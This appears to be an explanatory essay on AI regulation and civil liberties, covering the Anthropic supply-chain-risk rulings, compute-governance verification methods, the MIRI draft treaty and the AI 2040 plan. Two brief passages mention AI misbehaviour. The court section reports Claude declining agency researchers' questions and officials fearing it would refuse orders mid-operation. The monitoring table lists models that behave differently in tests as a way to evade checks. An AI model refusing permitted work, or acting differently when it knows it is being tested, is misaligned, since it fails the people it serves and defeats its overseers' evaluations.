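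| Outcome | Designation struck down on 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

The California court suspended the designation in March after finding it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", though the department remained free to use other contractors, as Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reported. In August the court made its order permanent. It ruled that the designation was invalid under the statute and also unconstitutional, because the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

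The D.C. judges asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to the government's evidence, Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that one possible operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Two of the three judges found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require hostile intent, but the third thought that it did.

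Some of the government's evidence was weak. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The department also skipped the notice procedure required by the statute, which the court treated as harmless error.

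Anthropic asked the full D.C. court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The second designation remains in force for now.

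The department had a legitimate concern, since an army can't let a supplier decide during an operation which lawful orders to carry out. But it could have addressed much of this by buying a different model. Banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic went much further. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the D.C. ruling may let agencies take a power associated with hostile or compromised suppliers and use it against American companies whose restrictions get in their way.

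The dispute supports the worry about vague terms, but it isn't a good argument against AI safety laws. Officials used existing procurement powers against a company that wanted limits on surveillance. They would have had those powers even if nobody had proposed an AI regulator.

### Captured regulators

Capture can happen without an emergency or a vague law. Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that politicians gain by rewarding well-organised groups and strengthening their country's armed forces, while most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside that country or after they leave office. He therefore expects that even if safety campaigners get laws passed, those laws will serve other interests.

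Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that environmentalists fought for and that now obstructs clean energy. He says it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms. He also describes a 2023 Senate hearing where Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, and then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind.

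Readers of Tabarrok's post made several good objections. One wrote that a fair comparison would also count successful laws, such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol. David Mathers replied that government can restrict private developers and fund military AI at the same time, so its military ambitions are no reason to leave the developers alone.

Another reader asked why companies that care about the next quarter's profit would do any better. Tabarrok answered that owners have to think about the future because it affects what their assets are worth. A farmer about to retire, for example, won't exhaust the soil if that would lower the price of the farm. But the farmer bears that loss, while a developer's share price won't reflect most of the harm its model does to other people. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways.

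Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supports some AI regulation, shares part of Tabarrok's worry. He thinks that rules based on testing models and fixing the problems could easily become a "selective pause" that spares the largest companies. He also thinks a general pause would be harder to capture than a more complicated rule. At a minimum, he would require developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody can secretly build human-level AI. Such reports would also help outsiders notice when a regulator was too lenient with one company.

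A regulator can be captured without becoming authoritarian. If it approves an unsafe model because the developer lobbied well, it has failed at its job, but voters can still replace the government that appointed its leaders. Chau describes a more threatening kind of capture, in which officials gain control of AI companies and make them censor people for the state. A user whose chatbot refused to discuss a political scandal would not know who had ordered the refusal, and so could not challenge it.

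### Control of a decisive technology

Voters can usually correct a bad law by electing a government that repeals it. This becomes harder if the law gives the government control of something its opponents need. Suppose a state takes control of all large stocks of AI chips to prevent dangerous training. Businesses, newspapers and public services come to depend on those chips, and the government can cut off any organization that opposes it. It can also use the chips to produce propaganda and monitor its critics. Elections may continue, but challengers become less likely to win.

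Controls on AI chips could require more intrusive monitoring than the controls on uranium that their supporters often cite as a precedent. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track it without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have a huge number of legitimate uses, and inspectors might have to look into many of them to find the dangerous uses.

Whether such a risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous AI would be without the controls. Suppose strict controls halved the chance of an AI catastrophe but added 10 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny, and both outcomes were equally bad. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe without controls at 80% should accept them, since they would remove 40 points of risk and add 10. Someone who put it at 10% should reject them, since they would remove only 5. People who consider permanent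 tyranny worse than extinction would need a higher chance of catastrophe to justify the controls.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo reached a similar conclusion in a reply to Kokotajlo in the comments on Tabarrok's post. He wrote that people who put the risk at around 10% may no longer be natural allies of those who put it above 80%. In his view, the regulation that the more pessimistic group thinks is sufficient has a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe.

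The calculation leaves out the risk that tyranny could arise even without controls on AI. Wei Dai, who says he has arguably lived under totalitarianism, thinks advanced AI makes it more likely and supports a pause partly for that reason. If controls reduced the risk of tyranny as much as they increased it, even the person who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should accept them.

The argument also applies mainly to control over a large share of the world's compute, because an office that licensed a few dozen models could not cut off an opposition party's computers.

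### Definitions, expiry dates and courts

Defenders of oversight reply that legislators can guard against much of this abuse by defining powers narrowly, setting expiry dates and providing for court review. The Anthropic rulings are a useful test of narrow definitions because both courts considered the same facts and record, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes. The designation failed under the statute about adversaries but survived under the one that covers any person. Different judges heard the two cases, so the wording may not fully explain the different outcomes, but the D.C. judges relied on it to explain why their result differed.

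An AI law could likewise specify which models it covers, perhaps by the amount of compute used in training, and list the harms that justify an order to stop. But a short list may leave out a danger nobody foresaw, the kind that most worried Bostrom.

Expiry dates force a legislature to vote again if it wants to keep a power. New Humanist criticises the European Union's AI Act because it requires periodic reviews but has no firm expiry date. An expiry date works well against powers that survive because nobody gets round to repealing them. It is less useful against a determined majority. Orbán's government, for example, could move from one emergency to the next. In Turkey, the emergency ended but the constitution adopted under it remained. An expiry date for an AI power would therefore also need to cover the agencies and rules created under that power.

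Courts can act quickly, as the California court did when it suspended one designation within weeks. In April, the D.C. court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military decisions during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court did not rule on the case until after the 180 days for removing Anthropic's products had passed. Judges might be just as reluctant to intervene if a government told them that a model threatened a catastrophe.

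Legal limits also work only if leaders obey them. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examines 853 declarations of emergency and classifies 115 (about 13%) as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. Surprisingly, declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because leaders had an extra rule to break.

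When President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, he ordered soldiers to seize the parliament building. The attempt failed overnight, which the Israel Democracy Institute credits to large public protests, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces. Yoon later lost office.

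## What has to be monitored: people, models or chips

Courts and expiry dates limit what officials may do with their powers, and legislators can also limit what officials see. An inspector who counts chips in a warehouse learns far less about private citizens than one who reads their conversations with a chatbot. The table compares six things an AI regulator could watch.

| What officials watch | Whose activity they see | What they learn about private people | What evasion looks like |
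|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and sales | A few manufacturers, their distributors and large buyers | Who bought many chips | Smuggling and shell companies |
| Data centres | Owners and large cloud customers | Who rented computing power, and how much | Hidden sites, or work split among several providers |
| Training runs | Developers | Anything personal in the training data | False reports, or training spread over many small clusters |
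| Released models | Developers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Little from testing, a lot from searching for copies | Models that behave differently in tests, and private copies |
| Users' conversations | Everyone who uses the service | Their health, politics, work and worries | Running an open-weight model at home |
| Researchers' work and publications | Scientists and engineers | What they study, who employs them and whom they work with | Unpublished work, or a move abroad |

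Reading users' conversations exposes the most about private people, but it would mostly catch careless users of commercial services, because a determined attacker can switch to an open-weight model. Testing a model before release need not involve its users. But once a developer has published the model's parameters, officials who wanted to stop people from using it would have to search private computers.

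### Why compute is the favoured object

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full statement of the case for regulating compute. Developers make AI from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free, whereas compute comes from physical machines. The paper lists four properties that make compute easier to govern:

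- Detectable: large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- Excludable: a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, but can't take back an algorithm that others have learned.
- Quantifiable: inspectors can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform.
- Few suppliers: a small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits.

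Sastry and colleagues also warned about threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentration of power. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and using compute controls only for risks that justify acting before harm occurs. Such controls can also miss small specialised models, which can be dangerous without using much compute.

Existing rules rely heavily on trusting developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all depended on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and had no independent technical way to check them.

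### What inspectors can already check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into two tasks: checking that declared uses of compute are what the owner claims, and making sure there are no undeclared uses. It describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

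The technical sources would mostly reveal what machines are doing, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade them until research advances substantially. The methods that deal most directly with people, whistleblower programmes and interviews, are the closest to ready because they need little preparation. The paper also warns that improved lie detectors would be open to abuse.

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms and found a similar mismatch. On-chip meters and cryptographic proofs of training, which a treaty between rivals would need most, are among the least mature. But cloud companies already keep billing records that show which chips a customer rented and for how long, so regulators could ask to be warned when a customer approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

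Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether a job is AI training. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. The software would also flag some honest customers. If the 5% error rate applied equally to every kind of job, 10,000 jobs with no AI training would set off 500 false alarms, and inspectors might want to look into each one.

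Governments have made the most progress on tracking where chips are. The American Chip Security Act would require a way to detect smuggling of exported AI chips, such as inspections, company statements or signals that show a chip's location. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which could give owners time to move smuggled chips before the auditors arrive.

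The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026, when Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence package. Without waiting for the vote, Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to install its verification tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. This kind of tracking shows officials which country a chip is in, but not what anyone is computing on it.

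### Proving a fact about training without revealing the data

To learn what a chip has computed, an inspector could read the developer's code and data, but developers want to protect their secrets and the data may contain personal information. A zero-knowledge proof offers a way round this. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work for AI. Suppose a developer has to show that it carried out one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on the data it declared:

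1. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the model's parameters and another of the training data, and gives both to the regulator. It can't change the model or the data afterwards without breaking the match.
2. It carries out the training step and records every intermediate result.
3. It expresses the step as a huge set of equations, which all hold only if it did the calculations correctly. Some functions are awkward to write this way, so it proves that those results appear in a table of correct answers.
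4. The regulator sends random challenges, and the developer answers each with a short calculation. A developer that had cheated would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.
5. The regulator checks the answers against the fingerprints, which takes seconds at most. It now knows that the declared step took place, but has seen neither the parameters nor the data.

Developers can combine the proofs for many steps into one certificate for a whole run, but the proofs take a long time to produce. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to a 90-day training run, the proof would take almost 250 years on the same hardware. These figures come from a low-compute form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model.

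*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the computation by having the developer prove the finished model's score on test sequences chosen by an auditor instead. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations the paper covered took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training had lasted. But the score doesn't show how much compute the developer used, so this method can't enforce a compute limit.

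A faster option is to repeat part of the training inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a chip meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check in which the enclave loads one block of the training, confirms that it matches the recorded fingerprints, redoes the calculations and compares the results. However, the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and *OVIG* (2026) calls this kind of hardware an important but incomplete safeguard.

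None of these checks would reveal a second training run that the developer never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes detecting such runs with a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, which would fingerprint all the traffic. An auditor would pick fingerprints at random, and the owner would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work without showing it to the auditor. If 1 record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

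Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, though they think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would catch the results of secret work as they left the building but not the work itself, and someone would still have to guard the site against hidden connections. Companies that serve chatbot users would also have to store what passed through the cables for as long as the agreement required, which would create a privacy risk.

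Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, says that only "a small group of engineers" is working on such technology. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he isn't an expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools that would let them keep running safely aren't ready.

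### Who the MIRI draft agreement would monitor

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its Technical Governance Team published one of the most detailed monitoring plans in November 2025. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It sets these limits on the compute used for training:

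| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start at slightly less compute than DeepSeek-V3 used, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025. For a monitored run, the developer would hand over its code and give officials supervised access to its training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing.

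The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to continuous inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. If officials suspected a secret site, they could demand access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The treaty would also allow limits on how many AI chips the world produces each year.

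These rules fall mainly on companies, and most hobbyists would notice little. However, officials might see personal information in training data and could inspect people leaving a suspected site. Governments would also make "reasonable" efforts to watch chip sales for signs that someone was assembling a large cluster.

The research restrictions affect individuals much more directly. They cover work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, methods of training it outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. If officials banned a topic, nobody could publish, teach or fund work on it. Verification could include interviews of researchers by American and Chinese officials, checks on where former AI researchers now work, and auditors placed inside some organisations. Each country would set its own penalties, and a footnote suggests governments might consider treating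 deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The number of people monitored depends on how broadly officials define the group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Major AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. Companies that make the hardware employ about a million, and tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing 5,000 specialists would seriously intrude on their lives, but interviewing millions of people would require a surveillance bureaucracy.

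The draft cites precedents for restricting research. Since 1946, American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret as soon as anyone produces it, even outside government. Officials also restricted cryptography as a military technology until 1996. These examples show that democracies have imposed such controls, but not that the controls were constitutional. A 1979 case about a planned article on the hydrogen bomb could have settled whether the nuclear rule violated freedom of speech, but the government dropped the case.

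The draft's main controls don't cover ordinary users' conversations, because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of 2025 were not dangerous enough to require it. They say that if developers trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also need controls on inference, which would be more invasive. This is an argument for restricting training early, and it means that the draft's protection of users depends on when governments adopt it.

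### The falling threshold

The best objection to relying on compute is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. A regulator trying to control a particular capability would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be about 4 × 10²³ after five years and 2 × 10²¹ after ten. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish training in 90 days, at the chip speed assumed in the MIRI draft. Today the developer would need about 13,000 H100s, costing roughly $400 million at 2025 prices.

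| Yearly fall | FLOP needed after 5 years | H100s needed | FLOP needed after 10 years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | About 700 | 3 × 10²³ | About 40 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²³ | About 50 | 2 × 10²¹ | 1, for 20 days |
| 6-fold | 10²² | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 1, for half an hour |

At the threefold rate, anyone with about $1.7 million to spend on chips could attain the capability after five years, and anyone with a single H100 could do so after ten. A 90-day run would fit within the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit after about six years, compared with less than four at the sixfold rate and more than eleven at the 1.8-fold rate. A regulator that started by watching a few dozen companies would have to watch many thousands of businesses and universities, and eventually private households.

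The last figure in the table is almost certainly unrealistic, since no trend of this kind can continue forever. But the estimates of the current rate are also disputed:

- The MIRI draft uses a threefold rate, based on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate from 231 language models that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means anything from a 1.8-fold to a 6.3-fold fall each year.
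- The figure of roughly sixfold comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looked for newer models that matched the capabilities of older ones with less compute.
- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether a steady yearly rate exists. It suggests that many of the measured gains came from using more compute, not from a stream of new inventions.

If the last view is right, efficiency may improve more slowly for someone with 16 chips than for a company with 100,000, and a ban on large training runs might slow the trend. That would weaken the objection but not remove it. Progress can also come in jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

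### Can regulators avoid watching everyone?

One reply is that compute controls only have to give governments time to prepare. Large developers would normally reach a dangerous capability years before anyone could train a model with that capability on a few chips. Governments could use those years to fix vulnerable software, stockpile vaccines and control other ingredients, such as synthetic DNA. Scher and colleagues support such defences but expect at least one AI-enabled threat to be too hard to defend against. They may be too pessimistic, but the delay is useful only if governments build the defences.

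Manufacturers could also redesign chips. Ansari describes a proposal to put thousands of tiny security circuits on each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. The circuits would count operations against a licensed allowance and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. By one estimate, such controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. They would therefore be in place after about five and a half to eight years, around when the capability would fall below the 16-chip limit at the threefold rate. The controls could limit what owners did without reporting on them, but whoever issued the licences could switch off other people's computers.

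Caps on chip production would make large clusters scarcer and easier to track. They would do little about the computers people already own, and would become less useful as the number of chips needed for dangerous AI fell to one.

The MIRI draft relies mainly on restricting research to slow the fall itself. Cutting the rate from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, for example, would extend the six years to more than sixteen. Scher and colleagues say that without such restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try. Their plan therefore avoids monitoring the public but restricts researchers, who would lose some freedom to study, publish and change jobs without scrutiny. That loss matters, but if the research ban worked, it would affect far fewer people than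 monitoring every powerful computer.

All these replies depend on governments choosing the least intrusive method that works. Critics have good reason to doubt this, given the state of the technology. A government in a hurry could already demand customer records and question staff, but it might wait years for a reliable zero-knowledge proof of a large training run. Officials used to reading the records would then have little incentive to switch to a tool that showed them less.

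Legislators could restrict inspectors to large clusters until privacy-preserving methods became practical, then require those methods. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar limit on scope and a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement action. But the falling threshold would create constant pressure to lower any size limit, so it matters who can change it. In an urgent case, the MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body lower the 16-chip limit immediately for up to 30 days. After that, the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change, but no national parliament would have to vote on it.

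## The dispute over the AI 2040 plan

The MIRI draft spares ordinary users by restricting researchers. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would instead require companies to publish their research and have governments inspect nearly all the large computers that run AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who warned of a "selective pause", leads the AI Futures Project.

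*AI 2040* describes, year by year, how the world might develop under Plan A, a course of action it recommends but doesn't predict. It assumes that the United States makes good decisions and that other countries pursue their own interests. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors designed Plan A to avoid both endings of their previous scenario, *AI 2027*, which were human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the *AI 2040* authors see a 5–20% chance of governments adopting something like Plan A. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

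### The parts of the plan

Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the text but isn't a listed author, explains most of the mechanics in *Introducing Plan A*. The main parts are:

1. A deal between the United States and China. They pause the training of new models, then resume under shared rules. Each country regulates its own companies and can verify what the other is doing, so there is no global regulator.
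2. Chip tracing. Both governments order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. Auditors use sales records to find the chips already sold. Alexander says the authors expect to locate 98.5% of them.
3. Inspected data centres. The two countries move these chips to licensed sites, where each side's auditors can check what the other side's chips are computing.
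4. Mutual shutdown. Either government can stop the other's chips, at first with crude kill switches and later with cryptographic software.
5. Public research. Frontier developers publish their algorithms and explain how they train their models.
6. No new open-weight models. From about 2030, the two governments stop large companies from training them.
7. Privacy tiers. Some services for consumers operate under zero data retention, which means that the provider doesn't store what users send or receive.

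The 1.5% of chips that auditors miss could still be a lot of compute. If a country had 2 million H100s (an invented number), 1.5% would be 30,000, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. AI 2040 calculates that a secret project of this relative size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. This is one reason the plan doesn't propose a permanent halt. Alexander adds that treaties eventually collapse, and that completely stopping chips and algorithms from improving might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

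The two countries would therefore raise a common limit on AI capabilities during the early 2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts. They would use AI systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

A deal that allowed compute to grow would make its own collapse more dangerous, because the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute. The plan addresses this risk with "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". *A short summary of AI 2040* describes a scenario in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips before they arrived. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

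Alexander says the equipment for checking data centres could be ready in one to two years. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic and think cheats could evade the technical methods until research advances substantially. If the equipment came late, governments would have to rely more on human inspectors or keep more data centres switched off.

### How power is supposed to spread

The AI 2040 plan predicts that power would spread because many companies would have AI of about the same quality. Any company with enough compute could use the published algorithms to build a comparable model, and the common limit would stop the leader from pulling away. Smaller countries would get a share of the compute and of the wealth from AI in return for obeying the rules. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander gives the plan's forecast that in 2035, about ten companies in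 three to six countries would have at least 25% as much compute as the leading company.

If the ten companies include the leader, the leader would hold at most 31% of the group's compute, since nine rivals with 0.25 units each would have 2.25 units to its 1. This would protect well against a corporate monopoly but less well against governments. Ten companies in three countries would answer to only three governments, each of which could pressure every company in its territory.

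Publishing the research might partly answer Brian Chau's fear that officials could censor people through AI companies without anyone knowing who gave the order. If a government ordered developers to train chatbots to favour the ruling party, outsiders would have a chance of finding the instruction. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that people deserve to know exactly what values developers put into their models, and he compared the disclosures to food ingredient labels.

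Some people who fear superintelligence think publishing AI research is a mistake. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict advanced methods to researchers with a security clearance and make spreading them a serious crime. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to tougher restrictions if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the harm. His commitment to open research is therefore less firm than the plan suggests.

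Spreading power can also make AI harder to control. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a tradeoff between control and distribution, in which a measure against one danger can make the other worse. Tom Davidson gives an example in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Researchers would have to publish even the algorithms that the Consortium, the plan's group of participating governments, considers too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could adopt all of them almost at once. During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would acquire enough compute to do this.

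Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts part of the point. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, he thinks building more data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious threat and both verification and compute destruction are reliable. If compute destruction failed, the measures meant to prevent a monopoly would leave more groups able to cause a catastrophe.

### How much privacy would users have?

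The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives the most detailed criticism of the plan's effect on freedom. It approves of publishing research but objects to the inspection of inference, because optical taps on data-centre cables would let governments read the traffic as plain text. In the scenario, AI does most economic work by the 2030s. People would use it to run a business, design a product or plan an election campaign, so whoever could read the traffic could monitor nearly all economic and political life.

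The privacy tiers are supposed to limit this, but the critic says they protect very little. These are the worldwide caps that the critic attributes to the plan, with each tier's share of the total:

| Type of service | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

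The middle tier presumably involves storing a random sample of what users send. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures when he replied to the post. He said the plan would still work with "a much larger fraction" of inference under zero data retention, which suggests the protected share is small. Alexander writes without qualification that Plan A calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. If the critic's figures are right, this is true only of a small tier that runs comparatively weak models.

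However, shares of compute understate how many conversations would be private. If one H100 running a small model could write 2,000 words a second across all its users (an invented figure), 100,000 of them could write about 2,000 words a day for every person on Earth. People could ask such a model about an illness or a divorce without leaving a record. But an opposition party that wanted the best available campaign advice, or a journalist with thousands of leaked documents to analyse, would have to use a stronger model. The people a government would most want to watch would therefore have the most reason to leave the protected tier.

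The critic also complains that nobody would enforce the privacy rules. The plan includes elaborate measures to stop the United States and China from cheating each other, but nothing comparable to stop either from reading its own citizens' conversations. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under the other courses he considers likely, since fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. He thinks only "Plan S", a long halt to AI development, is arguably less frightening. This is a fair argument for preferring Plan A to an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't show that the privacy rules would hold.

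### Alexander's comparison with drug regulation

Alexander thinks talk of a "global panopticon" greatly exaggerates the burden of the chip rules. He compares them to American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall, which can be addictive. Factories and pharmacies have to register, accept inspections and prove their premises are secure. The drug rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they haven't turned the United States into a dictatorship. Chip factories would be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them.

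He roughly estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile for burdensome regulation. He first estimated a move from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th. He expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few percent, which the normal fall in prices would soon outweigh.

Alexander also points to controls that already exist. Few people noticed in January 2026 when the Trump administration required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, check who those customers were supplying and certify that the chips would be physically secure. Banks already know who a customer pays, even for a $9.99 sandwich, and would alert the government if the seller was Iranian.

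His comparison works well for the chips. It also addresses the fear that people would need a licence for a laptop, because Plan A covers chips of the H100's class, and an H100 costs about $40,000. By the plan's estimate, anyone training a frontier model on consumer devices would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer devices looked likely to double, governments might cap it or require chips that can't train AI. This reassurance would weaken if training became much more efficient, so it depends partly on the plan's efforts to slow algorithmic progress.

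The comparison with medicine rules doesn't answer the objection about inference. Those rules are most intrusive where they reach individuals, since pharmacies have to enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. An equivalent rule for AI would require a record of what people ask it. Alexander's list of chip regulations leaves out the optical taps, so he and the critic are mostly arguing about different parts of the plan.

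Alexander points out that providers already monitor chatbot use. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The case shows that users have less privacy than many of them assume. But OpenAI held the records, and officials normally have to demand such records from the company, which can ask for reasons or go to court. A government tap on the cable would let officials bypass the company.

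### The ban on new open-weight models

A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to trust a provider or a government to respect their privacy. Plan A would gradually close off this option. Nobody would search private computers for existing models, but those would fall further behind each year.

AI 2040 gives two main reasons for the ban. Users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and terrorists might then use it to design biological weapons. A secret project could also start from a published model instead of training its own. AI 2040 forecasts that, without a slowdown, it would take only two months to get from AI that outperforms the best human experts to superintelligence, so a published model close to that level would greatly help anyone cheating on the deal.

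The first reason is open to doubt. Rescorla (2026), who writes about security, argues that it isn't practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI models. If so, keeping models closed would mainly hinder less skilled attackers, which might still prevent some attacks. The second reason doesn't depend on safeguards, because a closed model is useful to a secret project only if someone steals its parameters.

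Alexander accepts that the ban restricts freedom, but suspects that the models may disappear anyway. The latest ones cost more than $100 million to train. If a competitive model costs $10 billion in 2030, few companies will want to give it away. He also expects governments to grow more hostile as the models become more capable.

Publishing algorithms is supposed to make up for the ban on publishing models, since people who disliked one country's AI could use a comparable model from another country. Alexander has two doubts about this. A government might pass the ban but never require companies to publish their algorithms. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, who would then need some technical skill to get around the block.

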